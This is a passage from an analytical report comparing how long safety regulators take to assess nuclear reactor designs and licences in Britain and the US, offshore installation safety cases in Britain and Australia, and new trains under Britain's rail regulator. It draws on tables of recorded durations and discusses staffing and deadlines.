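Leaving out Step 1 accounts for half of the reduction from the guidance's 48 months to 24, but only about a quarter to a third of the reduction from the time real assessments have taken. The aim is much more than a change of definition, because the regulators would still have to roughly halve the time they take over the rest of the assessment.

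The regulators leave out initiation because they do not assess the design during it, and because its length depends partly on things they do not control, such as how well organised the company is and how familiar it is with British expectations. That is fair for measuring the regulators' performance, but initiation still takes the company time. The company can now do this work alongside early discussions with the regulators, which may save some months compared with doing one after the other.

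The stricter entry criteria are harder to evaluate. In the regulators' experience, assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the full set of documents arrives at the start. But in the Rolls-Royce assessment, detailed documents arrived throughout Step 2, the design was not frozen until eight months in, and inspectors could expect at least four versions of the case by the end. Somebody has to check whether earlier conclusions still hold after each new version, so avoiding these revisions would save work.

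But writing the documents takes as long as before, and more of it now has to be done before the assessment starts. Suppose a company needs 30 months to write its case. Under the old arrangement, it does 24 months of that writing during a 45-month assessment, so the whole process takes 30 + 45 − 24 = 51 months. Under the new one, it finishes writing before a 24-month assessment, so the process takes 30 + 24 = 54 months. The assessment is 21 months shorter, but the company gets its answer three months later. A company gets its answer sooner only if the assessment shortens by more than the lost overlap between writing and assessment.

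This calculation leaves out the rework that a settled design avoids, so it somewhat understates the benefit of the new arrangement. A vendor whose design is already complete, perhaps because another country has licensed it, would give up hardly any overlap and could gain nearly the full 21 months, while a vendor still designing its reactor might gain nothing.

The two years may also leave out time between Step 2 and Step 3, when a company can develop its case with advice from the regulators before asking to start Step 3. The joint statement does not specify whether this interval counts. It could affect comparisons between a future "two-year" assessment and older ones, since the UK ABWR and the UK HPR1000 moved from one step to the next without a break.

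Other measures could shorten the work itself. The regulators have a new joint policy on using foreign assessments, and experience with the BWRX-300 suggests that this can help when the timing is right. By spring 2027 they intend to replace their separate guidance with a single framework. They also plan to issue one joint decision on a design instead of two. They are aligning Step 2 with the design assessment for a site licence, so that a company can more easily reuse work from one in the other. Some companies now go straight to licensing, including Last Energy, which wants to build four very small reactors in South Wales. ONR will assess its design as part of that process. The regulators say that none of these changes will lower their standards.

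Staffing could be the tightest constraint. The UK ABWR assessment needed about 23 full-time inspectors from Step 2 onwards, and doing the same work in 24 months would take about 45. Foreign reviews and better documents should reduce the work, but the regulators would need more inspectors per design unless they cut it by almost half. They are also still assessing the Rolls-Royce SMR, which is in Step 3, have started on Natrium and are about to start on the Xe-100. The Environment Agency's September 2026 reply to ministers, quoted by World Nuclear News, describes securing enough nuclear expertise as "critical" to the reforms.

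The Xe-100 could be the first real test. World Nuclear News mentions about three years, but its report doesn't make clear whether this means the design assessment or the site licensing and permitting that follow. If it means the design assessment, it would fit a year of initiation plus two years of assessment. X-energy has an advantage that Rolls-Royce SMR lacked, because the American regulator has been discussing the design with the company since 2018 and X-energy expects to reuse documents that the Americans have reviewed.

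## Nuclear licences and construction permits in Britain and the United States

A company with an accepted reactor design still needs permission to build it on a particular site. Sizewell C's British site licence took 46 months, about half of that time because of land and ownership problems. In 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of three advanced reactors, 14 to 22 months after starting its formal reviews. An American construction permit allows more than a British site licence does.

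### The British site licence and its hold points

A company that skips GDA must supply the design information with its site licence application, and ONR holds it to the same final standards. Skipping GDA therefore affects the timing of the design work more than the amount. ONR says that Last Energy, which is taking this route, joined its early engagement scheme in May 2024 and announced in January 2025 that it intended to apply for a licence.

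Once a company has its licence, ONR controls the project through "hold points", legally binding stops that the company cannot pass without ONR's agreement. ONR places them where the risk changes significantly, such as at the start of nuclear safety-related construction. Loading the first fuel is another natural place for one. ONR's *Sizewell C* says the company will need permission for key stages of construction and commissioning, up to the start of commercial operation.

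These later permissions can come years after the licence. ONR licensed Hinkley Point C in November 2012. Its *Reports related to decision to grant licence* dates the assessment of the request to pour the first nuclear safety concrete to March 2017, 52 months later. A report on the pumping station followed in July 2018, and one on the concrete for the first reactor's main buildings followed in November 2018.

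Most of those 52 months probably had little to do with ONR. When the company received its licence, it still needed planning consent and environmental permits, and World Nuclear News' *First site licence for UK new build* reported that EDF, the French energy group behind the project, had yet to decide whether to invest. Still, using the licence date as the start of construction would put it more than four years too early.

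### Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C

EDF's subsidiary NNB Generation Company applied for the Hinkley Point C licence in July 2011. ONR granted it 16 months later, on 26 November 2012 (AFP, *First British nuclear licence in 25 years to France's EDF*, 2012). Lynch's *U.K. Grants First Nuclear Licence in 25 Years* (2012) reports that ONR spent more than three years assessing the company, which must include work before the application.

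Sizewell C took much longer, even though the plan is to replicate Hinkley Point C. ONR's *Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) gives the sequence:

- The company applied on 30 June 2020.
- ONR assessed the application from July 2020 to May 2022, about 22 months, and found that it met almost all the requirements.
- In July 2022 ONR announced that two matters stood in the way. The company did not have full rights to the land, and its shareholders' agreement gave a holding company control over key safety and security policies.
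- A new shareholders' agreement came into force in November 2022, and ONR accepted it in February 2023. The company also bought the land.
- ONR's project assessment report recommended the licence in April 2024, and it took effect on 7 May.

Because of the wait, ONR had to look again at subjects where something might have changed by the time the company had fixed the two problems. These included flooding, climate change and the possibility of a turbine breaking apart. ONR did not repeat the whole assessment.

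The dates don't show that copying Hinkley Point C saved any time on Sizewell C's licence itself. Even excluding the delay from land and ownership problems, ONR spent about six months longer on Sizewell C than the whole Hinkley Point C application had taken. This isn't too surprising, because much of a licence assessment concerns the company and the site, and copying a design doesn't resolve questions about either. The government was also still negotiating over the project's funding, so there may have been less pressure to finish quickly.

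The saving is more likely to be in the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), which had already taken 60 to 71 months for the UK EPR and which Sizewell C did not have to repeat. At Hinkley Point C, GDA ran alongside licensing and finished a month after the licence was granted, so it added little or nothing to the wait for the licence. Not repeating GDA could therefore have saved a lot of inspectors' time without saving much calendar time.

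Neither project would have met the one-year target for site licensing that ONR and the NRC agreed in 2025.

### The American routes

An American company can choose between several routes, named after the parts of the federal regulations that contain them.

Under Part 50, the oldest route, an applicant applies first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. Under Part 52, it can apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and, subject to conditions, operation. It can also settle some questions beforehand, including questions about the site, through an early site permit. A design certification approves a reactor design by regulation for use at any suitable site, while a standard design approval is a more limited approval by NRC staff.

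Part 53, which the NRC finalised in March 2026, is open to any type of reactor. Part 50 was written around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to seek exemptions from rules that did not fit. The NRC says Part 53 removes that need.

The closest American equivalent to a safety case is the safety analysis report. A company applying for a construction permit submits a preliminary version, which describes the site and the preliminary design, sets out the main design criteria, analyses how the plant would behave in accidents and identifies research the company still has to do. The final version, for the operating licence, covers the finished design, the plant's operating limits, and the plans for operating it and handling emergencies. The regulator can therefore grant a construction permit while difficult questions remain open, provided it can reasonably expect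 the company to resolve them before operation.

Licensing a reactor in two steps is expected to take longer than licensing it in one. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, cited NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven years for a construction permit followed by an operating licence. Both estimates assumed a high-quality application.

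### Recorded American durations

The NRC first checks whether an application is complete enough to review. If it is, the NRC "dockets" it and the formal review begins. The times in the table run from docketing to the final decision.

| Application | Docketed | Decision | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000, design certification | June 2002 | January 2006 | 43 |
| Two AP1000s at Vogtle, Georgia, combined licence | May 2008 | February 2012 | 44 |
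| NuScale's first design, design certification | March 2017 | January 2023 | 70 |
| NuScale US460, standard design approval | July 2023 | May 2025 | 22 |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (Natrium), construction permit | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (BWRX-300), construction permit | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 |
| Long Mott, Texas (four Xe-100s), construction permit | About May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 |

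The NRC's recent decisions in the table took about a third as long as the earlier ones, but the times are not directly comparable. The recent decisions are for construction permits or a staff approval, which settle less than a certification or a combined licence. NRC staff also finished NuScale's safety evaluation in August 2020, after 41 months, and the remaining 29 of its 70 months went on turning the approval into a regulation.

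Kemmerer has the fullest record. Its developer, TerraPower, applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) gives 14 May as the docketing date. The NRC originally planned to finish its safety evaluation in August 2026, 27 months after docketing. In July 2025 it brought the date forward to the end of that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to review TerraPower’s construction application within 19 months* (2025). It finished the evaluation on 1 December 2025, and the commissioners voted for the permit on 4 March 2026.

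NRC (2026) describes this as a technical review of "less than 18 months", although the dates give about eighteen and a half. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* says the NRC missed its revised target by three months, because it counts up to the permit's approval. According to ExchangeMonitor, the target was for the safety evaluation and the environmental review, and the NRC met it for both.

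TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* credits the speed of the approval to a complete application, quick answers to questions, the NRC's staff, Congress and the president's orders. The design also helped, because TerraPower separated the reactor from the equipment that stores heat and generates electricity, so the NRC did not have to license that equipment.

The 14 months at Clinch River exclude an earlier review of the site, because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had held an early site permit since 2019. According to the NRC announcement carried by Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, after about 11 months. The rest of the time went to a public hearing in August and the decision.

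Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026) gives 9 November as the date of the Long Mott permit and 18 months as the length of the review. The docketing month in the table is calculated from these figures.

The NRC also publishes how its reviews compared with their planned length and staff effort. These figures come from NRC:

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate |
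| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor, construction permit | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| NuScale US460, standard design approval | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| Kemmerer, construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

The NRC's review of Kemmerer took a third less time than planned but only 11% less effort. The NRC seems to have done most of the work it had budgeted for in fewer months, with more people working at once or less waiting between tasks.

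Hermes 2 gives better evidence about reuse than Sizewell C does. Hermes 1 and 2 are small reactors that the American company Kairos Power planned for neighbouring sites in Tennessee, with much of the design in common. The review of Hermes 2 took 10 months, compared with 18 for Hermes 1. It also took 43% less effort than planned, even though the plan was already shorter than the one for Hermes 1, so reuse reduced the work as well as the time. Both reactors are much smaller than a power station like Sizewell C, so the eight-month reduction is not a good guide to how much time copying a large plant would save.

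### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor and at most a year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations.

The NRC immediately adopted an 18-month schedule for new reactors, but it covers less of the process than the order does. The NRC says its schedule runs from the end of the completeness check to the final safety evaluation, whereas the order's period runs from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision. Kemmerer's review took about 18.5 months on the NRC's basis, but about 24 months from filing to the commissioners' vote.

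The NRC says it will set fixed deadlines for final decisions in a future rulemaking. For now, the 18 months are closer to a service target than a decision deadline, although the NRC has reporting duties if a safety evaluation is late. It has also capped the fees it can charge for these reviews, which gives it a financial reason to avoid prolonging them. Its instructions to staff cover delays caused by the applicant.

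Of the three construction permits, only Clinch River's came well within the order's 18-month limit. Long Mott's took the full 18 months from the start of the formal review, so adding a completeness check like Kemmerer's, which lasted about two months, would put it over the limit. Kemmerer's also exceeded the limit, but TerraPower had applied more than a year before the order.

All three plants still need an operating licence. If the construction permit and operating licence reviews each take 18 months, a company using Part 50 could spend 36 months under review, with several years of construction between the two. No company has yet completed both reviews for one of these reactors.

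Most of the new rules came too late to explain the shorter reviews. In March 2026 the NRC said it was on target to have its rules ready by the 23 November deadline, according to ANS's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed more than a dozen final rules for later dates, including the main reactor licensing rule, planned for February 2027.

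Of the rules the NRC has completed, the one on contested hearings could save the most time. These legal proceedings, in which opponents challenge an application, often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application instead of afterwards. The NRC explains that another new rule lets a company reuse safety findings from a demonstration reactor that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised.

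### The dispute over the limit

Supporters of the limit think the NRC had become slow without making reactors safer. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, examined public records on power increases, licence renewals, design certifications and early site permits. Its *Examples of NRC Performance* reports that reviews became significantly longer and more expensive over time, and attributes this to attention to matters with a negligible effect on safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argued in 2021 that small, simpler reactors need reviews of one to three years because longer ones put off investors and customers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) also cites dependence on foreign technology as a reason to act.

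The NRC itself says that speed and rigour can go together. NRC (2026) calls the order a "catalyst" for its reforms.

Critics think a fixed date pressures inspectors to stop asking questions. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued after the Kemmerer safety evaluation that the NRC had rushed it to meet the president's schedule. He was particularly worried that the reactor lacks the kind of physical containment that conventional plants have. Because his objection is partly to the design, another year of review would not have removed it, but it would have given NRC staff more time to test TerraPower's case for doing without such containment.

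The critics' concern also applies to changes in who checks the NRC's work. In November 2026 the NRC announced that its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support. The change should save time on familiar designs, but someone will have to decide early which issues are significant, and a mistake could keep a problem from the committee members, who are best placed to find it.

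The Breakthrough Institute, which supports faster licensing, points out that the Kemmerer review became quicker without major changes to the regulations. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes cuts of up to eight months in construction permit schedules to running reviews in parallel, better management and the way the NRC worked with the advisory committee. This is good evidence that some of the earlier review time was wasted, but it is also a reason to doubt that the NRC needs to narrow the committee's role to go faster.

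The figures on staff effort count against the strongest version of the criticism, because a review that skipped a third of its work would probably have come in much further under budget. But they can't show whether the staff asked the right questions. The operating licence reviews will provide better evidence, because they could expose problems the NRC should have caught before construction.

### Comparing the two countries

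The fairest comparison uses the time from an accepted application to the decision. ONR has no direct equivalent of docketing, so the British figures start from the application.

| | British site licence | American construction permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months to decision | 16 (Hinkley Point C), 46 (Sizewell C) | 14 (Clinch River), 18 (Long Mott), 22 (Kemmerer) |
| Design | Broadly suitable, as after GDA Step 2 | Preliminary design and safety analysis |
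| Environmental review | Separate, by other bodies | Part of the NRC's review |
| Construction | Needs ONR's further permission | Allowed |
| Operation | Needs ONR's further permission | Needs a separate operating licence |

On this basis, the American permits took less time than Sizewell C's licence and about as long as Hinkley Point C's. But the British licences do not allow construction. A closer comparison is the time from the licence application to permission for the first nuclear safety concrete, which was about 68 months for Hinkley Point C. That figure includes the wait for investment, so it overstates how long the regulator needed. Two British projects and three American ones are too few for a reliable average.

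Both countries have reviewed the same reactor, the BWRX-300. Step 2 of the British assessment took 12 months and did not grant permission to build. The American review for Clinch River took 14 months, helped by an earlier site permit, and ended with permission to build. The regulators were sharing their work, so neither figure shows how long one of them would have needed alone.

The Xe-100 will test how much time a second regulator can save when the first has already finished its review. ONR says it and the NRC have agreed that the second to review a design should accept as much of the first's work as it can. But the American approval of Long Mott rests on a preliminary safety analysis, and ONR will need more detail before it allows construction in Britain.

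## Offshore installations: legal periods and how often they are met

Offshore regulators work to periods of months, while nuclear regulators take years. A British operator must submit the safety case for a new production platform at least six months before operation, and Australia's regulator has 90 days to give its first answer on a new case. Neither period limits how long acceptance may take. More than half of Britain's first offshore cases, submitted in 1993, were still waiting for acceptance 16 months after the submission deadline.

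### A new British platform, step by step

The operator's first formal submission is the design notification. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of an oil and gas platform to send it before the field development plan, which supports a request for consent to develop the field. The operator must send the notification early enough to act on any comments the authority makes within three months of receiving it. To submit the plan on 1 September, for example, the operator should send the notification by 1 June, or earlier if comments could require design changes.

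Late submissions were a problem under the original rules of 1992, which called this document a design safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that some of the first 13 arrived too late for the assessment to have much effect on the project. A few of these projects were already well advanced when the rules took effect. HSE also noted that a detailed submission is almost always a late one, because a design gains detail as it develops. The 2015 regulations require only what an operator can reasonably provide at the time of submission, which should make it easier to submit early.

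Between submitting the design notification and the safety case, the operator must report any material change to the notified information. The authority can also demand documents relevant to preparing the case, and must give the operator at least 14 days to supply them.

The safety case is due six months before operation. Operation legally begins when the operator starts drilling the platform's first well that could release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes aboard through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. An operator that plans to start such drilling in March 2029 and production in September 2029 must therefore submit its case by September 2028. If it counted back from production, it would submit six months late.

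Wells need separate notifications, with much shorter periods:

| Submission | Minimum notice | What the authority does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design notification, production platform | Enough to act on comments made within three months | Must reply, with comments or to say it has none |
| Safety case, production platform | Six months before operation | Must accept the case before operation |
| Safety case, mobile rig | Three months before the rig moves in British waters to operate there | Must accept the case before the move |
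| Most well operations, including all drilling | 21 days | Can object |
| Work on a well from a production platform that inserts a pipe or alters the well, without drilling | 10 days | Can object |
| Two or more installations working together | 21 days | Can object |

For the last three, the company may go ahead when the notice period ends unless the authority objects. A well operation can therefore start without a reply from the authority, but a new platform cannot. Wells probably get this lighter treatment because there are so many of them. In June 1995 a minister told Parliament that HSE expected around 65 well notifications a month under the 1992 rules (Hansard, 1995).

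### When HSE plans to decide

Every period in the table is a notice period. The regulations' provisions on safety cases and on the authority's powers set no date by which the authority must accept or refuse a case. The dates come from HSE's working timetable, which counts days from submission:

| Stage | Production platform | Mobile rig |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial review | 2–15 | 2–15 |
| Specialists raise formal issues | 16–85 | 16–40 |
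| Company answers them | 17–104 | 17–59 |
| Manager checks progress | 85–120 | 40–66 |
| Specialists finish their assessments | By 170 | By 80 |
| Manager prepares a recommendation | 171–175 | 81–85 |
| Decision | 176–180 | 86–90 |

HSE allows 90 more days for a platform's safety case than for a mobile rig's. Half of the extra time is for studying the case and raising issues, and the other half is for reviewing the company's answers. The company gets no extra time to reply. In both timetables, it has 19 days to answer an issue it receives on the last day for raising them.

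An operator that submits on the last lawful day leaves itself almost no margin. Six calendar months come to between 181 and 184 days, so if HSE kept to its timetable, its decision would arrive one to eight days before the planned start. If the operator has a drilling crew on hire from that date, even a short extension would cost it money. Submitting a month or two early reduces that risk at little cost, provided that the case is ready.

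The regulations set no time limit for an operator to supply missing information. They also set no deadline for the decision, so there is no clock to stop while information is outstanding, and the operator bears the consequences of any delay. Between days 85 and 120, HSE's manager checks whether late or inadequate answers put the decision date at risk. If a case has little prospect of acceptance, HSE aims to return it within the first 15 days.

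The authority can also notify the operator that it considers the proposed safety measures insufficient. The operator then may not start up until the authority tells the operator that it no longer considers them insufficient.

HSE's timetable is a plan and contains no record of how often HSE keeps to it. Australia's regulator does publish figures on its punctuality.

### Australia's 90 days

NOPSEMA must first respond to a new safety case within 90 days and to a revision within 30, but that response need not be a decision. For example, NOPSEMA might ask for more information on day 70 and give the company the legal minimum of 30 days to reply. The reply would not be due until day 100, so on day 90 NOPSEMA could write to say that it expects to decide by day 130. It would have met its deadline, but the company could wait another 40 days for a decision.

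Operators and NOPSEMA agree the scope of validation before the 90 days begin, and NOPSEMA counts this step separately. In 2025, operators submitted 90 proposed scopes and 109 new and revised safety cases.

NOPSEMA's figures for 2025 are:

| | New safety cases | Revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 13 | 96 |
| First notification given | 15 | 99 |
| First notification on time | 100% | 100% |
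| Assessment completed | 14 | 99 |
| Accepted, as a share of those completed | 86% | 82% |

The rows do not cover exactly the same cases, because some that NOPSEMA answered or completed in 2025 had arrived in 2024. It accepted 12 of the 14 new cases and 81 of the 99 revisions, counting any accepted with conditions or limitations.

NOPSEMA also corrects its figures after publication. It reported 97% punctuality for the first quarter of 2025 in an earlier edition, and in a later one, from May 2026, it lowered the number of revisions notified to 95 and the number completed to 94. These changes are too small to affect the overall pattern.

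NOPSEMA's tables do not give the number of days to final acceptance, but the counts show that acceptance can come well after the first notification. In the third quarter of 2025, NOPSEMA gave a first notification on eight new cases but completed only three assessments of new cases, so at least five of the eight had no final decision by the end of September, although all of them count as on time. In 2022, it gave first notifications on 92 revisions and completed 68 assessments of revisions, so at least 24 were still undecided at the end of the year.

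The acceptance rates leave out cases that the operator recalled or cancelled, so the share of all submissions that end in acceptance could be lower. The rate for new cases is less reliable than the rate for revisions because it covers only 14 cases, and it ranged from 50% to 100% between quarters. The rate for revisions rose from 74% in the first quarter to 92% in the fourth, but one year is too short to tell whether operators are submitting better cases.

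### Britain's first cases, 1992 to 1995

In the first British round, the regulator received a whole industry's safety cases at once. The round followed the fire on the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended in November 1990 that every offshore installation have a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

HSE set up an Offshore Safety Division in April 1991 to do the work. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the division's chief executive, reports that the division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year, including 108 inspectors. It aimed to have about 400 staff by April 1994. HSE therefore did much of its recruiting before the cases arrived.

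The government made the regulations in November 1992 and brought them into force on 31 May 1993. Companies with existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their cases, and could keep operating without an accepted case until 30 November 1995. Barrell told the industry press that the two years between these deadlines were to give HSE "time to carry out the assessments".

Companies had only a year between the making of the regulations and the deadline for submitting safety cases, but many had started earlier because they knew roughly what to expect from Cullen's report. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), Amerada Hess began work on the case for its floating production vessel AH001 in early 1991 and submitted it in January 1992, as one of six voluntary trials. Preparation therefore took about a year for an installation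 that was already operating and that the company considered a good starting point.

Shell's British operating company had 29 cases to prepare. Each ran to 300 or 400 pages, took "months or thousands of man hours" and cost £1 million to £1.5 million. HSE may have been partly responsible for the length. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?*, recalls that HSE's inspectors at first pressed for great detail so that they could judge the argument and later hold the operator to it. The larger documents were less useful to the people working on the platforms.

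**Time to acceptance.** HSE received 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline. By 31 March 1995, 16 months later, it had accepted 89 of them and had not yet accepted the other 127 (59%). It finished by the end of November 1995, so the median time from the deadline to acceptance must have been between 16 and 24 months.

Most of that was probably time spent waiting in a queue. HSE assessed the cases in a planned order, starting with 61 priority cases agreed with the industry. These included at least one from each operator, so that every company would get early feedback and HSE's staff would get practice on different kinds of installation. A case late in the order could wait a year or more even if no one found fault with it.

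HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments by the end of March 1995 but completed 92. It then caught up, and Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports 225 acceptances by the deadline. On that count, HSE accepted between five and six cases a month in the first 16 months and 17 a month in the last eight. More staff and more practice probably explain part of the increase. The deadline must have mattered too, because any installation without an accepted case would have had to stop operating.

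The totals vary slightly between sources. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995) counts 219 accepted cases, 126 for fixed structures and 93 for mobile installations. There were fewer cases than platforms because one case could cover several platforms. Conoco, for instance, used a single case for five similar gas platforms under the same management system.

HSE raised its concerns in "issue notes", ranked by severity. A company had to resolve a Level 1 issue before acceptance, while a Level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 HSE had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. That is nearly three for each case received, or more than six for each assessment completed. The true average lies between the two, because some notes concerned cases that HSE was still assessing. Counting notes understates the number of exchanges, since from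 1994 HSE increasingly discussed a concern informally before putting it in a note.

HSE looked at how companies had answered the notes in a limited sample of cases. About 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it to supply further information. If the sample was typical, companies could have avoided many of the questions by explaining themselves better at the start. Some submissions had arrived with pages missing or in the wrong order.

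Some of the resulting improvements were substantial. One floating production platform got six new mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection to the routes to the lifeboats. The improvements HSE gives as examples cost from about £10,000 to about £8 million each.

HSE refused none of the cases, according to Baily, who worked on the assessments. But HSE's evaluation says the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The owner had not shown that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig.

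Baily explains that operators did not have enough time to make every necessary improvement before the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a programme of further work. Among the 19 companies that gave HSE's researchers cost data, spending on preparing cases peaked in 1993, while spending on remedial work peaked in 1994 and was almost as high in 1995. Remedial work accounted for about 80% of the £971 million total from 1992 to 1995, and preparing the cases for about 14%.

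HSE met the November 1995 deadline for more than 200 installations, which is impressive, but it did so partly by leaving improvement work until after acceptance. A regulator that required the improvements to be in place first would have needed longer.

If 108 offshore inspectors had worked on nothing else for two years, they would have spent just under one inspector-year on each of the 225 cases. The real figure was probably lower, because they had other duties. Even twice as many inspectors would have spent less than two inspector-years per case, compared with about 91 for the UK ABWR reactor design.

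Baily's figures also give a rough estimate of how long assessments took after HSE had dealt with the first round. HSE accepted another 42 submissions after the deadline and had 31 under assessment on 31 May 1996. If the 42 cover the six months to that date, HSE was accepting seven a month, and the 31 represented about four and a half months' work. That is also the average time a submission spent in assessment, if submissions arrived at a steady rate. If the count runs to the article's publication in August, the estimate rises to just over six months. The submissions covered modifications, abandonments and new installations, so the case for a new platform may well have taken longer than the average.

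## Rail: authorising new trains, infrastructure and operators

Britain's rail regulator tells applicants to allow four weeks for its decision on a new train, while the EU process takes about five months. Both periods start only after independent bodies have checked the train against technical standards and reviewed how the applicant assessed its risks.

### What the applicant submits and who checks it first

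The main part of an application is the technical file. ORR's *Approach to Authorisation under the Interoperability Regulations* (2021) asks for technical descriptions and drawings, test methods and results, calculations, and the requirements for operating and maintaining the train. The applicant adds any exemptions from the standards, a declaration that it has verified the train, and reports from up to three independent bodies:

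| What the body checks | Name in Britain | Name in the EU | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with common technical standards | Approved body | Notified body | Certificate |
| Compliance with extra national rules | Designated body | Designated body | Certificate |
| The applicant's management of risk | Assessment body | Assessment body | Safety assessment report |

In Britain the applicant appoints these bodies and sets the scope of each one's work. The applicant must keep the approved body engaged for the rest of the project, and much of the checking therefore happens while engineers are still designing, building and testing the train. An assessment body is compulsory only for a "significant" change, but a new train usually counts as one.

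The assessment body's review is the part of this process most like assessing a safety case. The applicant has to identify the hazards and show that it has reduced each risk so far as is reasonably practicable. It can rely on a recognised standard, compare the train with a similar system, or estimate the risk directly. If a door could trap a passenger, the applicant might show that the door meets an established standard or has a good record on an earlier train. For a new kind of door that no standard covers, it would have to estimate how often the door could fail and how badly it could hurt someone. That probably takes longer, which favours trains built from familiar parts.

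The assessment body's report is either "supportive" or "non-supportive". ORR describes a non-supportive report as essentially a rejection, after which the applicant must provide more evidence and ask for an updated report. ORR warns applicants against "finding a form of words" to satisfy an assessor when they need tangible evidence. An applicant that receives a non-supportive report may spend months correcting the problem, but ORR's four weeks exclude any time spent on this before the application.

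### Why four weeks is possible in Britain

ORR's guidance tells applicants to allow "at least" four weeks, and a novel or complex train can take longer.

ORR has often seen most of the evidence before the formal application arrives. For a new type of train, it suggests three meetings and three reviews of draft documents:

| Point in the project | Contact with ORR |
| --- | --- |
| Before conceptual design | Meeting about the project's scope, risks and route to authorisation |
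| Before detailed design | Meeting about the standards that apply and the timetable for evidence |
| After detailed design | Review of the project plan and the description of the train |
| After testing | Review of test results and risk documents |
| Before commissioning or trial operation | Meeting about the checking bodies' open questions |
| Before final submission | Review of the nearly complete file |
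| Final submission | At least four weeks for ORR's review |

The meetings and reviews are voluntary. ORR sends comments but does not say at these stages whether the train will pass. It introduced this approach in 2021, after investigating how well authorisation was working, and expected it to spread the work more evenly over each project.

ORR can also authorise a train with conditions that place extra limits on how the operator may use it. A minor unresolved problem therefore need not delay the decision, but an authorised train may still be under restrictions.

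There are also few cases. ORR lists 24 authorisations in 2025. Seven were for rolling stock, and only one of those, Hitachi's Class 810, was for a new passenger train.

When a design runs late, it is easy to cut the assessor's time. ORR recommends that applicants rate any change to the schedule by colour, with amber for a review that starts late but keeps its full length and red for one that the applicant has shortened. This is a sensible rule for any project that depends on an outside assessment.

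ORR's list gives the date of each decision but not of the application, so it does not show how often ORR meets its target.

### The decision's share of a new fleet's schedule

A four-week decision by ORR can be a small part of the time it takes to get a train authorised. ORR authorised Hitachi's Class 810 on 16 May 2025. If the decision took four weeks, ORR received the complete application on about 18 April. If Hitachi followed Giles Turner's advice on exemptions, it started thinking about them two years before that, in April 2023. The decision would then have taken four of the last 108 weeks, or less than 4%. The earlier dates are estimates based on ORR's advice, and Hitachi's real ones may have been different.

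The share would be even smaller if measured from an earlier contract to the first passenger service. Four weeks would be a tenth of that time only if the manufacturer got from contract to first passengers in 40 weeks. The EU's five months would be a tenth of a 50-month project.

"Authorisation" can also refer to several dates, because ORR often authorises different versions of the same train:

| Train and manufacturer | First authorisation listed | Later authorisations | Months from first to last |
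| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 730, Alstom | February 2022 | November 2022 (running units coupled together), January 2024 (Classes 730/0 and 730/2) | 24 |
| Class 197, CAF | January 2022 | November 2022 (version with European signalling equipment), June 2023 (first-class version) | 17 |
| Class 93, Stadler | December 2023 | April 2025 (speed increase to 110 mph) | 16 |
| Class 810, Hitachi | May 2025 | May 2026 (upgrade) | 12 |

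Using the last authorisation date instead of the first would add one to two years to the measured duration of these projects. The first date is usually better for estimating when a fleet could start work, if the version ORR authorised first is the one the operator needs. The gaps between the dates are weak evidence of how fast ORR works, because a manufacturer may have planned the later versions from the start.

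### Stations, lines and signalling

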